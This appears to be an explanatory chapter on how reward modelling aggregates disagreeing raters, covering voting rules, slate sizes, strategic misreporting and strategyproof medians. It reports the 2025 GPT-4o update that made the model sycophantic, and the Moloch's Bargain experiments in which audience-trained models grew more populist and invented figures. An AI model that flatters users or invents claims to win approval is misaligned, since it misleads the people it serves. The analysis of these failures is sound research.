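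Full-size reward models usually train the embedding along with the final layer, so they can separate responses that a fixed embedding places too close together. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from embeddings that treat different responses as identical, and it shrinks as the embedding becomes more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, and it tends to grow because a more detailed embedding reveals more of them.

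In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. If the embedding represents the first and third responses identically, both get the same score and the model predicts a tie, although the third wins two-thirds of the time. If the embedding separates all three, matching the win rates would require each response to score ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the next. This is impossible because the score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero.

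Dong and colleagues tested this on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, using two pretrained text encoders. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also proved that training the embedding and the scores together is not guaranteed to find that level. These results support the view that neural reward models still face an aggregation problem, but the experiments measured overall fit and didn't count how often a model reversed a unanimous preference. The theorem on linear rewards identifies a failure to test for in full-size reward models, but how often it happens there is still unknown.

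## Training on an audience's favourite

The methods so far all have raters compare two responses at a time. Developers could instead show several responses and record only each rater's favourite. When the five raters see all three responses, three pick the one at 0 and two pick the one at 0.5. The majority gets what it wants because more than half of the raters share a favourite. When favourites are more scattered, a response in the middle can be many people's second choice but few people's first, and training then moves the model to one side.

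### From pairs to full ballots

Suppose the pool contains m responses and each rater sees a random slate of k of them. A common way to learn scores from such picks is the softmax choice model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The predicted chance that a rater picks x from slate S is

e^(r(x)) / (sum of e^(r(y)) over all y in S)

As in the proof for pairs, the slope of the loss is the predicted share of picks minus the actual share, so with the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted total number of picks equals its actual total.

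If response x has a higher score than response y, it also has more predicted picks. In a slate that contains both, x has the larger predicted share. Any slate that contains x but not y has a counterpart with y in place of x, and x has a larger predicted share against the same opponents than y does. Over all slates, x therefore has more predicted picks, and so more actual ones. Nguyen (2022) proves in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* that the scores rank responses by how often people pick them, even when the choices don't fit the softmax model. As with pairs, this assumes free scores.

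The next step is to count the picks. A fully decisive rater picks a response exactly when the slate contains nothing that the rater ranks higher. If the response is in place j of the rater's ranking, the other k − 1 members of the slate must all come from the m − j responses below it. The number of such slates is

C(m − j, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Place j in a rater's ranking is therefore worth that many points. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, derive a general formula for voters who each see a random subset of candidates, and this is the case in which only the top pick earns a point.

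With slates of two, place j is worth m − j points, which is the Borda count. With slates that contain the whole pool, first place is worth one point and the other places are worth nothing, which is plurality, the rule that elects the candidate with the most first choices. Other slate sizes fall between these two rules. With five responses, slates of three give 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 points, and slates of four give 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

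If all raters share the same tastes and differ only by random error, ranking responses by how often they are picked puts them in order of true value at every slate size, as Nguyen proves for common models of such error. Larger slates also require fewer choices to find the best responses, although the gains shrink as slates grow. A developer who treats disagreement as noise therefore has good reason to prefer large slates. But when raters want different things, changing the slate size also changes the voting rule.

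The rule changes because developers discard everything below the top pick, not because of the number of responses on the screen. If raters rank the whole slate and developers turn each ranking into all of its pairs, a response in place j beats, on average, (m − j)(k − 1)/(m − 1) of the other members of its slate. This number is proportional to m − j, so the rule is again the Borda count, whatever the slate size.

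### How the centre loses

Suppose nine decisive raters judge three responses, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Four of the raters are at 0.1, two are at 0.48 and three are at 0.9. The median rater is at 0.48, the mean is about 0.45 and the midpoint of the extremes is 0.5, so all three centres are closest to the response at 0.5.

| Response | First choices | Result against each of the others | Pairwise wins |
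|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | Loses 4–5 to 0.5, beats 0.9 by 6–3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Beats 0.1 by 5–4, beats 0.9 by 6–3 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 3 | Loses 3–6 to both | 6 |

The response at 0.5 wins by majority vote and by number of pairwise wins, but the fewest raters rank it first. If the raters see all three responses and each picks one, the response at 0.1 gets the highest score.

Strong training makes the difference much larger. With full slates, the fitted scores are the logarithms of the vote counts, so the response at 0.1 leads the one at 0.5 by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often, a model trained at strength 10 produces the response at 0.1 about 95% of the time and the one at 0.5 less than 0.1% of the time. A model trained on scores fitted to the same raters' pairwise comparisons would produce the response at 0.5 about 82% of the time.

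In a larger pool, the centre can lose well before the slate includes every response. Add responses at 0.3 and 0.7, and let each of the nine raters see every possible slate of a given size. They then make the following numbers of picks:

| Slate size | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 17 | 12 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

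Increasing the slate from two responses to three moves the winner from 0.5 to 0.1. With five responses, nobody picks the ones at 0.3 and 0.7, although a majority prefers the one at 0.3 to the one at 0.1.

Near-duplicates do more damage to plurality than they did to pairwise counts. Adding a reworded copy of the response at 0.1 to the earlier pool of three splits the four raters who like that response evenly between the two versions. Each version gets two votes, so the response at 0.9 wins with three, even though it would lose a pairwise comparison with any of the others by six votes to three.

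A rule based on favourites moves away from the centre when raters are careful and consistent. If every choice is close to random, training on favourites leads to the mean at any slate size, as training on pairs did. Suppose utility again falls with the square of distance, and the nine raters see all three responses and pick each with a probability proportional to e^(η × utility), so that a higher η means more consistent choices. The response at 0.5 gets the most picks until η reaches about 4.45, at which point the raters at 0.1 pick their favourite about 65% of the time.

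### Evidence from elections

Spatial models of elections show how far from the centre a plurality winner can be. In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) place voters evenly along a line from 0 to 1. They prove that any candidate who isn't exactly at 0 or 1 can win a plurality election if enough other candidates enter in the right places, because the new candidates split the remaining votes. If candidates take random positions, the winner's position becomes evenly distributed along the line as the number of candidates grows, so the centre loses its advantage.

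Tomlinson and colleagues compare this with instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. If voters are spread evenly and any candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the winner comes from that range. This is because once only one candidate remains there, more than a third of the voters rank that candidate first, so that candidate can't be eliminated next. Methods that always elect a Condorcet winner do better still, as Black's theorem implies.

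Instant runoffs offer less protection when voters form camps. With the nine raters, the response at 0.5 has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first, and then the response at 0.1 beats the one at 0.9. Political scientists call this a centre squeeze. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) finds that a centre squeeze is usually the reason when instant runoff voting elects an especially weak candidate in spatial models.

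In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (2024), Atkinson, Foley and Ganz argue that Alaska's first instant runoff election suggested that the system may fail to elect the candidate voters most prefer. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) reproduces simulated elections for Arizona in which instant runoff winners tend to be much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners.

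*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) compares nine standard voting systems by placing simulated voters and candidates on a square with sides of length 1. In the polarized scenario, 55% of the 5,000 voters cluster around one point and 45% around another, and one of the five candidates stands between the two clusters. Mukherjee measured the distance from each result to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. Plurality, two-round runoffs and instant runoffs all missed it by 0.232 because each elected a candidate from the larger cluster. The best standard system missed it by 0.028. The ranking of the systems stayed the same in 200 repetitions with new voters. But Mukherjee chose the candidates' positions, and the simulated voters always vote honestly.

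Plurality sometimes picks a winner near the centre. *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* (2026) reports that in simulations where one camp outnumbered the other 70 to 30, the larger camp's winner happened to be near the mean of the whole electorate. This gave plurality an advantage, which disappeared when the camps were equal. A developer whose raters mostly agree could therefore use full slates for years without seeing a problem.

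All of this takes the candidates as given, as Black's theorem does. If candidates can move, as in the Hotelling-Downs model, slate size has an even sharper effect. Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko (2013), in *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules*, restate a theorem by Gary Cox for voters spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let s₁ be the points for first place, s̄ the average over all places and sₘ the points for last place. Candidates who want as many points as possible can all settle at the same position only if

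c = (s₁ − s̄)/(s₁ − sₘ)

is at most 1/2, and that position must lie between c and 1 − c.

In a random slate of k responses, only the one picked earns points, so the average score is s₁/k and last place gets zero. This gives c = 1 − 1/k. With pairs, c is exactly 1/2, and the median is the only position where all candidates can settle together. No such position exists for slates of three or more.

If every candidate is at the median, each gets 1/k of the picks from slates that include it. A candidate who moves slightly to the left becomes the favourite of almost half the voters, which is more than 1/k whenever k is greater than 2. A model trained on people's favourites among its own answers has only a loosely similar incentive to leave a crowded centre, because a model that mixes several answers isn't a group of rival candidates.

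### Competing for simulated audiences

The best-known experiment on training models to win over an audience is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts, and measured whether the messages became more deceptive or inflammatory as they became more popular. Each slate contained only two messages.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each task, the models received 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source. A model wrote two messages for each item, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20, working from short character descriptions. Some described film characters, such as Dorothy from *The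 Wizard of Oz* and the bitter former star of *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the message that lost the audience's vote and trained the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. They then had the trained and untrained models compete for the simulated audience's votes, where a 50% share would mean no improvement. They separately used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harmful content.

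| Model and training | Election votes | Populist speeches | Speeches with figures not in the source | Social media votes | Posts with figures not in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% | – | 1.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% | 55.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% | 57.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% | – | 7.8% |
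| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% | 52.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 52.4% | 5.5% |

Trained models won more votes in both tasks, and their campaign speeches became more populist. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". In social media posts, Qwen invented figures more often after training, and Llama did so less often. In sales, Llama won about 56% of the votes after training. Qwen's share barely rose, but its rate of misleading pitches increased from 0.9% to 1.4% with rejection fine-tuning.

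The abstract links a 4.9% gain in vote share to 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from two different models and training methods. The vote share gain is for Llama with text feedback, where disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%. The increases in the abstract are for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. The increases in disinformation and populism are also relative. The largest in the paper, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

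The check for "disinformation" was broad, flagging any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. An accurate statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere would count, and so did a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The populism check was also broad, looking for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou compared the checks with human judgments on 100 messages and found good agreement for most of the checks. This supports the counts, but the definitions are still broad.

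Some of the increase may not come from the audience. When a model writes two drafts and keeps one, the chance that the winner contains an invented figure is at most twice the chance for a single draft, so a model that imitated the winners perfectly would at most double its rate. Qwen's rate on social media rose 2.4-fold with rejection fine-tuning, so chance or a side effect of fine-tuning probably explains part of the rise. A model trained on randomly chosen drafts would have helped to separate these causes, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

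They repeated the experiment with a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again gained the models votes, and on average populism rose by 19.3% and misleading sales pitches by 18.0%. Disinformation in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%, whereas it had risen by 22.1% with the first audience. Because the models, tasks and voting rule were the same in both runs, this is direct evidence that the electorate affects what a model learns. It also makes the finding on populism much stronger than the one on disinformation.

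El and Zou tested only the sales task on people. Participants saw pairs of descriptions for 49 products and preferred the ones from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know enough to punish invented facts. Since GPT-4o mini simulated every member of the audience, the 20 voters probably disagreed with one another less than 20 people would.

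We can learn little about plurality from the experiment, because with two messages the favourite is also the majority's choice. Vote-splitting can't explain the populist language for the same reason. Spatial theory would predict a move toward the median member of the audience, but the biographies fixed each candidate's politics, so the models could mainly change how they presented them. El and Zou suggest that populist language may appeal to many kinds of people. Training used only the winner of each vote, not the margin, so we can't tell whether the winning speeches were polarizing.

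### Thumbs up for flattery

Training on an audience's approval had already gone wrong in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

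The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company presented this as an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or separate tests of each change.

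A made-up example shows how a new reward could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the original reward scores a balanced answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the original has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer has the higher combined score once w exceeds 0.4. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the training strength is 10, the trained model flatters about 22% of the time when w is 0.35 and about 78% of the time when w is 0.45.

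OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. The new model did well in standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the positive results from users. The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so, like the new reward, they were liable to favour flattery that users enjoyed.

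OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that one default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

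The two accounts differ slightly on whether the signal was new. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, while the second says the update added a reward based on it. Both could be true if OpenAI used the feedback in another form to train earlier models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that this was the first such reward, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

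In the nine-rater example, all the raters judge the same three responses, so pleasing one camp means displeasing another. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or down is judging an answer to their own message, often about their own work or beliefs. Two users with opposite politics can each get an answer that agrees with them, and both can click thumbs up. In spatial terms, the model can move to each user's ideal point in turn instead of choosing one position on a shared line. No rule for combining the thumbs would reveal a conflict, since the users hardly disagree about wanting approval. The fault lies in the signal, which measures how an answer feels at that moment instead of whether it helped.

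### Clicks compared with stated wishes

Neither *Moloch's Bargain* nor the GPT-4o incident provides a comparison of two aggregation rules on the same raters, so neither can show that a different rule would have produced better messages. The nearest comparison comes from social media feeds, and it keeps the people the same while changing the signal.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's ranking algorithm selected tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the participant about each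 tweet.

The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and more hostile to the participant's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Its political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's tweets. They valued its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations, so the posts people engaged with weren't the ones they said they wanted.

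Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile overall than the algorithm's feed. This was mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the participant's own side, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. There were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that participants would have welcomed.

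This evidence is about signals from a recommender system, not about how to combine the judgments of people who disagree. Each feed served one person, so nobody had to compromise, and the people attacked in hostile tweets had no say in the ranking. When tweets tied on a participant's stated wishes, Milli and colleagues tried choosing those without hostility toward opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing participants more tweets from their own side.

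## Averages, medians and raters who exaggerate

The calculations so far have assumed that raters answer honestly, if sometimes carelessly. But a rater who knows how developers combine the answers may be able to get a model closer to the one they want by answering falsely. Social choice theorists call a rule strategyproof if misreporting never gets a voter a better result. Under any other rule, the trained model may depend on raters' incentives to misreport as well as on what they want.

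### Pulling on an average

Suppose developers ask each of the five raters for their ideal share of warnings and train the model toward the mean. Honest reports give a mean of 0.3. If the two raters whose ideal is 0.6 both report 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.46, which cuts the gap between it and their ideal by more than half. If the developers use the median, the same exaggeration has no effect, because the other three raters still report 0.1 and the median stays there.

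Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example with ratings from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Honest ratings average 5. If the first rater gives a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to 3, but the median stays at 6.

The three raters at 0.1 can also exaggerate. If they report 0 while the other two report 1, the mean is 0.4. No rater can then get a result they prefer by changing only their own report, because the three who want fewer warnings are already at the minimum and the two who want more are at the maximum. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, describe the general result, which Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy proved in 2005. When people with different ideal points on a line all act in their own interest under the mean rule, everyone whose ideal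 point is above the result reports the maximum, and everyone whose ideal point is below it reports the minimum. At most one person, whose ideal point equals the result, reports anything else.

When everyone exaggerates, the mean no longer measures how much people want. The result of 0.4 is the share of raters who want more warnings than they get.

### Why exaggeration fails against a median

With an odd number of raters, let m be the median when one particular rater reports honestly. Suppose this rater's ideal point is below m (the argument is symmetric if it is above). Any other report below m leaves the median unchanged, because the same number of reports remain on each side. A report above m either changes nothing or moves the median up, away from the rater's ideal. If the rater's ideal point is m, the rater already has the best possible result. So no false report helps the rater, whatever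 the others report.

The proof requires only single-peaked preferences, so it doesn't matter whether raters mind too many warnings as much as too few. Groups can't gain by misreporting together either, because to raise the median, at least one member with an ideal point at or below it would have to report a point above it, and that member would end up worse off.

In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have this property. He considered rules that use only the reported ideal points, treat all raters alike, and never pick a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. With n raters, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed points chosen in advance. For the five raters, developers would choose four fixed points:

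| Fixed points | Result for the five raters | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | Takes the highest report |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | Stays at 0.3 unless all raters are on the same side of it |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | Matches the mean when everyone exaggerates |

The third rule gives the mean of these raters' honest reports without rewarding exaggeration, but only because the developers happened to pick 0.3 beforehand. The match in the last row holds for any ideal points between 0 and 1, if the fixed points are 1/n, 2/n and so on. Developers who average the reports of strategic raters therefore get the same result as one of Moulin's rules without choosing that rule. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, found a similar connection between strategyproof algorithms and what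 happens when people manipulate algorithms that aren't strategyproof.

A model fitted to numerical ratings is drawn toward their mean if developers choose a loss function based on squared errors, and toward their median if they choose one based on absolute errors. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) credits Ofer Dekel and colleagues with proving in 2010 that absolute-error fitting is strategyproof when each person supplies one data point. Raters usually judge many responses, so this result doesn't cover ordinary reward modelling.

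### When the options don't form a line

The median's success against exaggeration depends on restricting what raters can want. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, every rule that picks a single winner either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards misreporting.

The cycle from the three-colour experiment shows why, at least for rules that elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose the rule breaks the cycle by picking red. The rater who ranks the colours green, blue, red can pretend to like blue best. Two of the three raters then put blue first, so blue wins, which the rater who lied prefers to red. If the rule had picked green or blue, another rater could have gained by lying in the same way.

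This cycle couldn't happen if the colours were positions on a line. One colour would lie between the other two, and no rater would rank it last, but in the cycle each colour is some rater's last choice.

Conitzer and colleagues add that voters have less incentive to manipulate the result when they don't know how others will vote or which rule will apply. Most raters are presumably in this position. But developers often can't guarantee that raters will stay uninformed, and Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on raters' ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

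### Burying the compromise

Standard reward modelling, which ranks responses by pairwise wins, gives the majority in the running example a reason to lie. If all the raters answer honestly, the response at 0.5 beats the majority's favourite by seven wins to six. The three raters at 0.1 can change this result by falsely picking 0.8 over 0.5, which moves 0.5 to the bottom of their rankings, a tactic voting theorists call burying.

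| Response | Wins with honest answers | Wins if the majority buries 0.5 | Wins if the minority also misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The three raters can make their favourite win if each lies about only one of the three pairs. The response at 0.8, which nobody likes best, then comes within one win of it. The two raters at 0.6 prefer 0.8 to 0, so if they expect this, they can pretend to like 0.8 best. The response at 0.8 then wins, although all five raters prefer the one at 0.5.

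Burying can also hurt the raters who do it if training is weak. In an illustrative case, scores are fit to the raters' manipulated answers, and the starting model produces all three responses equally often. At a training strength of 1, the trained model answers at 0.8 about 33% of the time, compared with 11% when raters are honest, and the majority raters' average distance from the model's answers rises from 0.32 to 0.37. At a strength of 10, the model nearly always gives the top-scoring answer, and burying reduces their average distance from 0.39 to 0.14.

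Under majority comparisons, neither group can gain by lying. The response at 0 is the majority's favourite, and the majority's three of the five votes are enough for it to beat both others whatever the minority reports.

Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that win counting can reward misreporting. In their survey, An and Du conclude that developers should treat data collection as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics for designing rules that still work when participants act in their own interest. The choice of pairs shown to raters then matters as much as the formula for combining their answers.

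### Hiding hesitation

Because reward modelling treats consistent picks as a sign of strong preference, a rater who would honestly pick A 60% of the time can exaggerate by always picking A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves that exaggerating always benefits the rater if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training.

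Under these conditions, the trained model has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery in which the model answers each question by following a randomly drawn rater. A rater who slightly prefers A would want the model to produce A every time they are drawn, not just 60% of the time. Exaggerating more always helps the rater, so they have no best report.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF is strategyproof in their setting when raters are already fully decisive and so have nothing left to exaggerate. They also give a bound showing that RLHF approaches this limit exponentially fast as raters become more decisive.

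The burying example seems to contradict this, because those raters were fully decisive and still gained by lying, but the model uses the votes differently in the two cases. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model chooses between two options at a time, with probabilities that match the raters' votes on average. In the burying example, strong training makes the model produce only the highest-scoring of three responses, so a false vote between the responses at 0.5 and 0.8 can change whether the model gives the one at 0.

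Drawing raters at random ignores how much each person cares. When a small group has a strong preference and everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, this lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in real judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, so the lottery's losses were limited in those cases.

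### One strategic rater among many

Developers could try to maximize welfare directly by estimating each rater's reward function and choosing the model with the highest total reward across raters. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single dishonest rater can ruin this method.

This example sketches their proof, with numbers added for illustration. Four raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.25 each. The fifth cares only about humour, with a weight of 1, the highest the method allows. Response A has an accuracy of 0.99 and no humour. Response B has no accuracy, a humour level of 0.1, and a formality of 0.995, which nobody cares about. If all five raters report honestly, A totals 0.99 and B totals 0.1.

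Now suppose the fifth rater answers as if only formality mattered, giving it a weight of 1. B's total rises to 0.995, so B wins. The fifth rater gains 0.1, but the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Smaller amounts of humour can bring the true total as close to zero as we like. This is a worst case, since it requires a response with a large amount of some feature that no rater values.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no fully strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. They turn the training problem into an election and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It implies that a deterministic strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed rater or choose only between two fixed responses.

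Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise response at 0.99, for a total of 4.95. A rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, whose total value is 1, about a fifth of the compromise's. A rule limited to two fixed responses can do even worse, since both may be worth nothing to everyone. Choosing randomly among such rules doesn't raise the guarantee above 1/k.

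### A median for reward models

To get past this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what raters can want and which models are possible, much as Moulin did with the line. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For every combination of weights within those margins, take the median weight across raters, one feature at a time.
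4. Choose the model that does best if the least favourable of these medians is the true one.

The method requires developers to know who made each comparison. It also assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others.

The last assumption makes the method strategyproof when the weights are known exactly. If features are independent, the best model pushes each one as high as possible when its median weight is positive and as low as possible when it is negative. A majority vote between "more" and "less" therefore decides each feature. A rater in the majority already gets the result they want, and a rater in the minority can't change it by claiming a stronger preference.

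With real data, errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median weight, so the guarantee is only approximate. For n comparisons per rater and d features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

gain from misreporting ≤ κ√(d/n)

lost welfare ≤ √(d/k) + κ′k√(d/n)

κ is large when a rater's comparisons cover the range of possible models poorly, and κ′ measures the same thing for the best model only. Halving the possible gain from misreporting takes four times as many comparisons. Adding raters shrinks the first source of lost welfare but increases the second, so if the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second source constant.

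The first term also depends on a lemma that the median weight approaches the mean weight as raters are added. The lemma holds when weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. In the invented Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean value of 1.2 but a median value of −1, however many users take part. The method would therefore omit the grant, as win counting did.

The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives a reason to doubt that the features of chatbot answers are independent: a very helpful response might necessarily involve some risk of harm. If so, developers can't settle helpfulness and harmlessness by separate votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave rewards that aren't weighted sums to future work, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover neural reward models.

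### When raters want their own report chosen

The median's guarantee also depends on what raters are trying to achieve. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who want influence for its own sake. In each round, each rater reports how likely one response is to be better than another and wants the system to give that report as much weight as possible.

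If the system uses the median report, a rater with an unusual opinion has no chance of having their report chosen if they are honest, but may have one if they copy the others. Hao and Duan show that all reports then converge on a single number, which may have nothing to do with what anyone thinks. This doesn't contradict Moulin, whose voters care about where the result lies and not whose report produced it. But even Moulin's voters could get stuck on an arbitrary number. As Puppe and Rollmann note, if everyone reports that number, no single person can move the median, so nobody has a reason to change.

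Hao and Duan propose weighting raters by their accuracy. After each round, the system learns which response customers actually preferred, and multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error of the rater's reports)

where α sets how quickly weights fall. If a rater believes the probability is P and reports q, the expected squared error is (q − P)² + P(1 − P). This is lowest when q equals P, so honesty preserves the most weight. With the α that Hao and Duan recommend for five raters and 100 rounds, about 0.12, a rater with an average squared error of 0.25 ends up with about 9% of the weight of one whose error is 0.05.

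They prove that over time, the system does about as well as if it had known from the start which rater was most accurate. Neither averaging nor the median guarantees this. Their simulations support the result, though they generated the raters' opinions and the correct answers at random. The scheme also needs a correct answer to score raters against. In Coyne's terms, it suits raters who provide evidence about what customers will like. It doesn't help when raters disagree about values and no later event shows who was right.

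### How much one rater can move the result

An incentive to exaggerate matters less if each rater has little influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure influence by comparing everyone else's welfare with and without one person's data. When standard RLHF weights all raters equally in their setting, each of N raters accounts for 1/N of the average effect. Their largest set of chatbot judgments, the Community Alignment dataset, includes 2,387 raters with at least 20 comparisons each, so one rater's share is about 0.04%. A rater would therefore gain only a little by exaggerating.

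Rules that protect individuals spread influence less evenly. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a rule that lets no rater lose more than 5% of the maximum welfare that rater could get. The few raters who would otherwise have fallen below this floor then accounted for almost all the effects that people had on each other. Removing one of them would have left everyone else better off. Such a rule probably gives these raters more to gain from overstating their objections, though the researchers didn't test this. They calculated all these effects from estimated preferences, without training a chatbot for each case.

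The median doesn't always limit influence either. If one of the three raters at 0.1 drops out, the mean rises only from 0.3 to 0.35, but two raters remain at each value, so any point from 0.1 to 0.6 is a median. If instead the two raters at 0.6 each register a second account, they outnumber the others four to three and the median jumps from 0.1 to 0.6. Conitzer and colleagues list resistance to this trick, called false-name-proofness, as a separate property that matters when people vote online.

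### Do real raters behave strategically?

There is little direct evidence that people who rate chatbot answers misreport their judgments to steer the model. The closest evidence comes from experiments on related tasks.

Puppe and Rollmann tested the mean and a version of the median in a laboratory. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects, and the experimenters assigned each participant an ideal division. Under the mean rule, participants mostly made extreme proposals when it was easy to see that this would help them. Under the median rule, more of them reported honestly, although fewer than the theory suggested. Participants whose reports didn't affect the result often had no reason to be honest, and many gave false reports that did them no harm. The median still produced higher average welfare than the mean.

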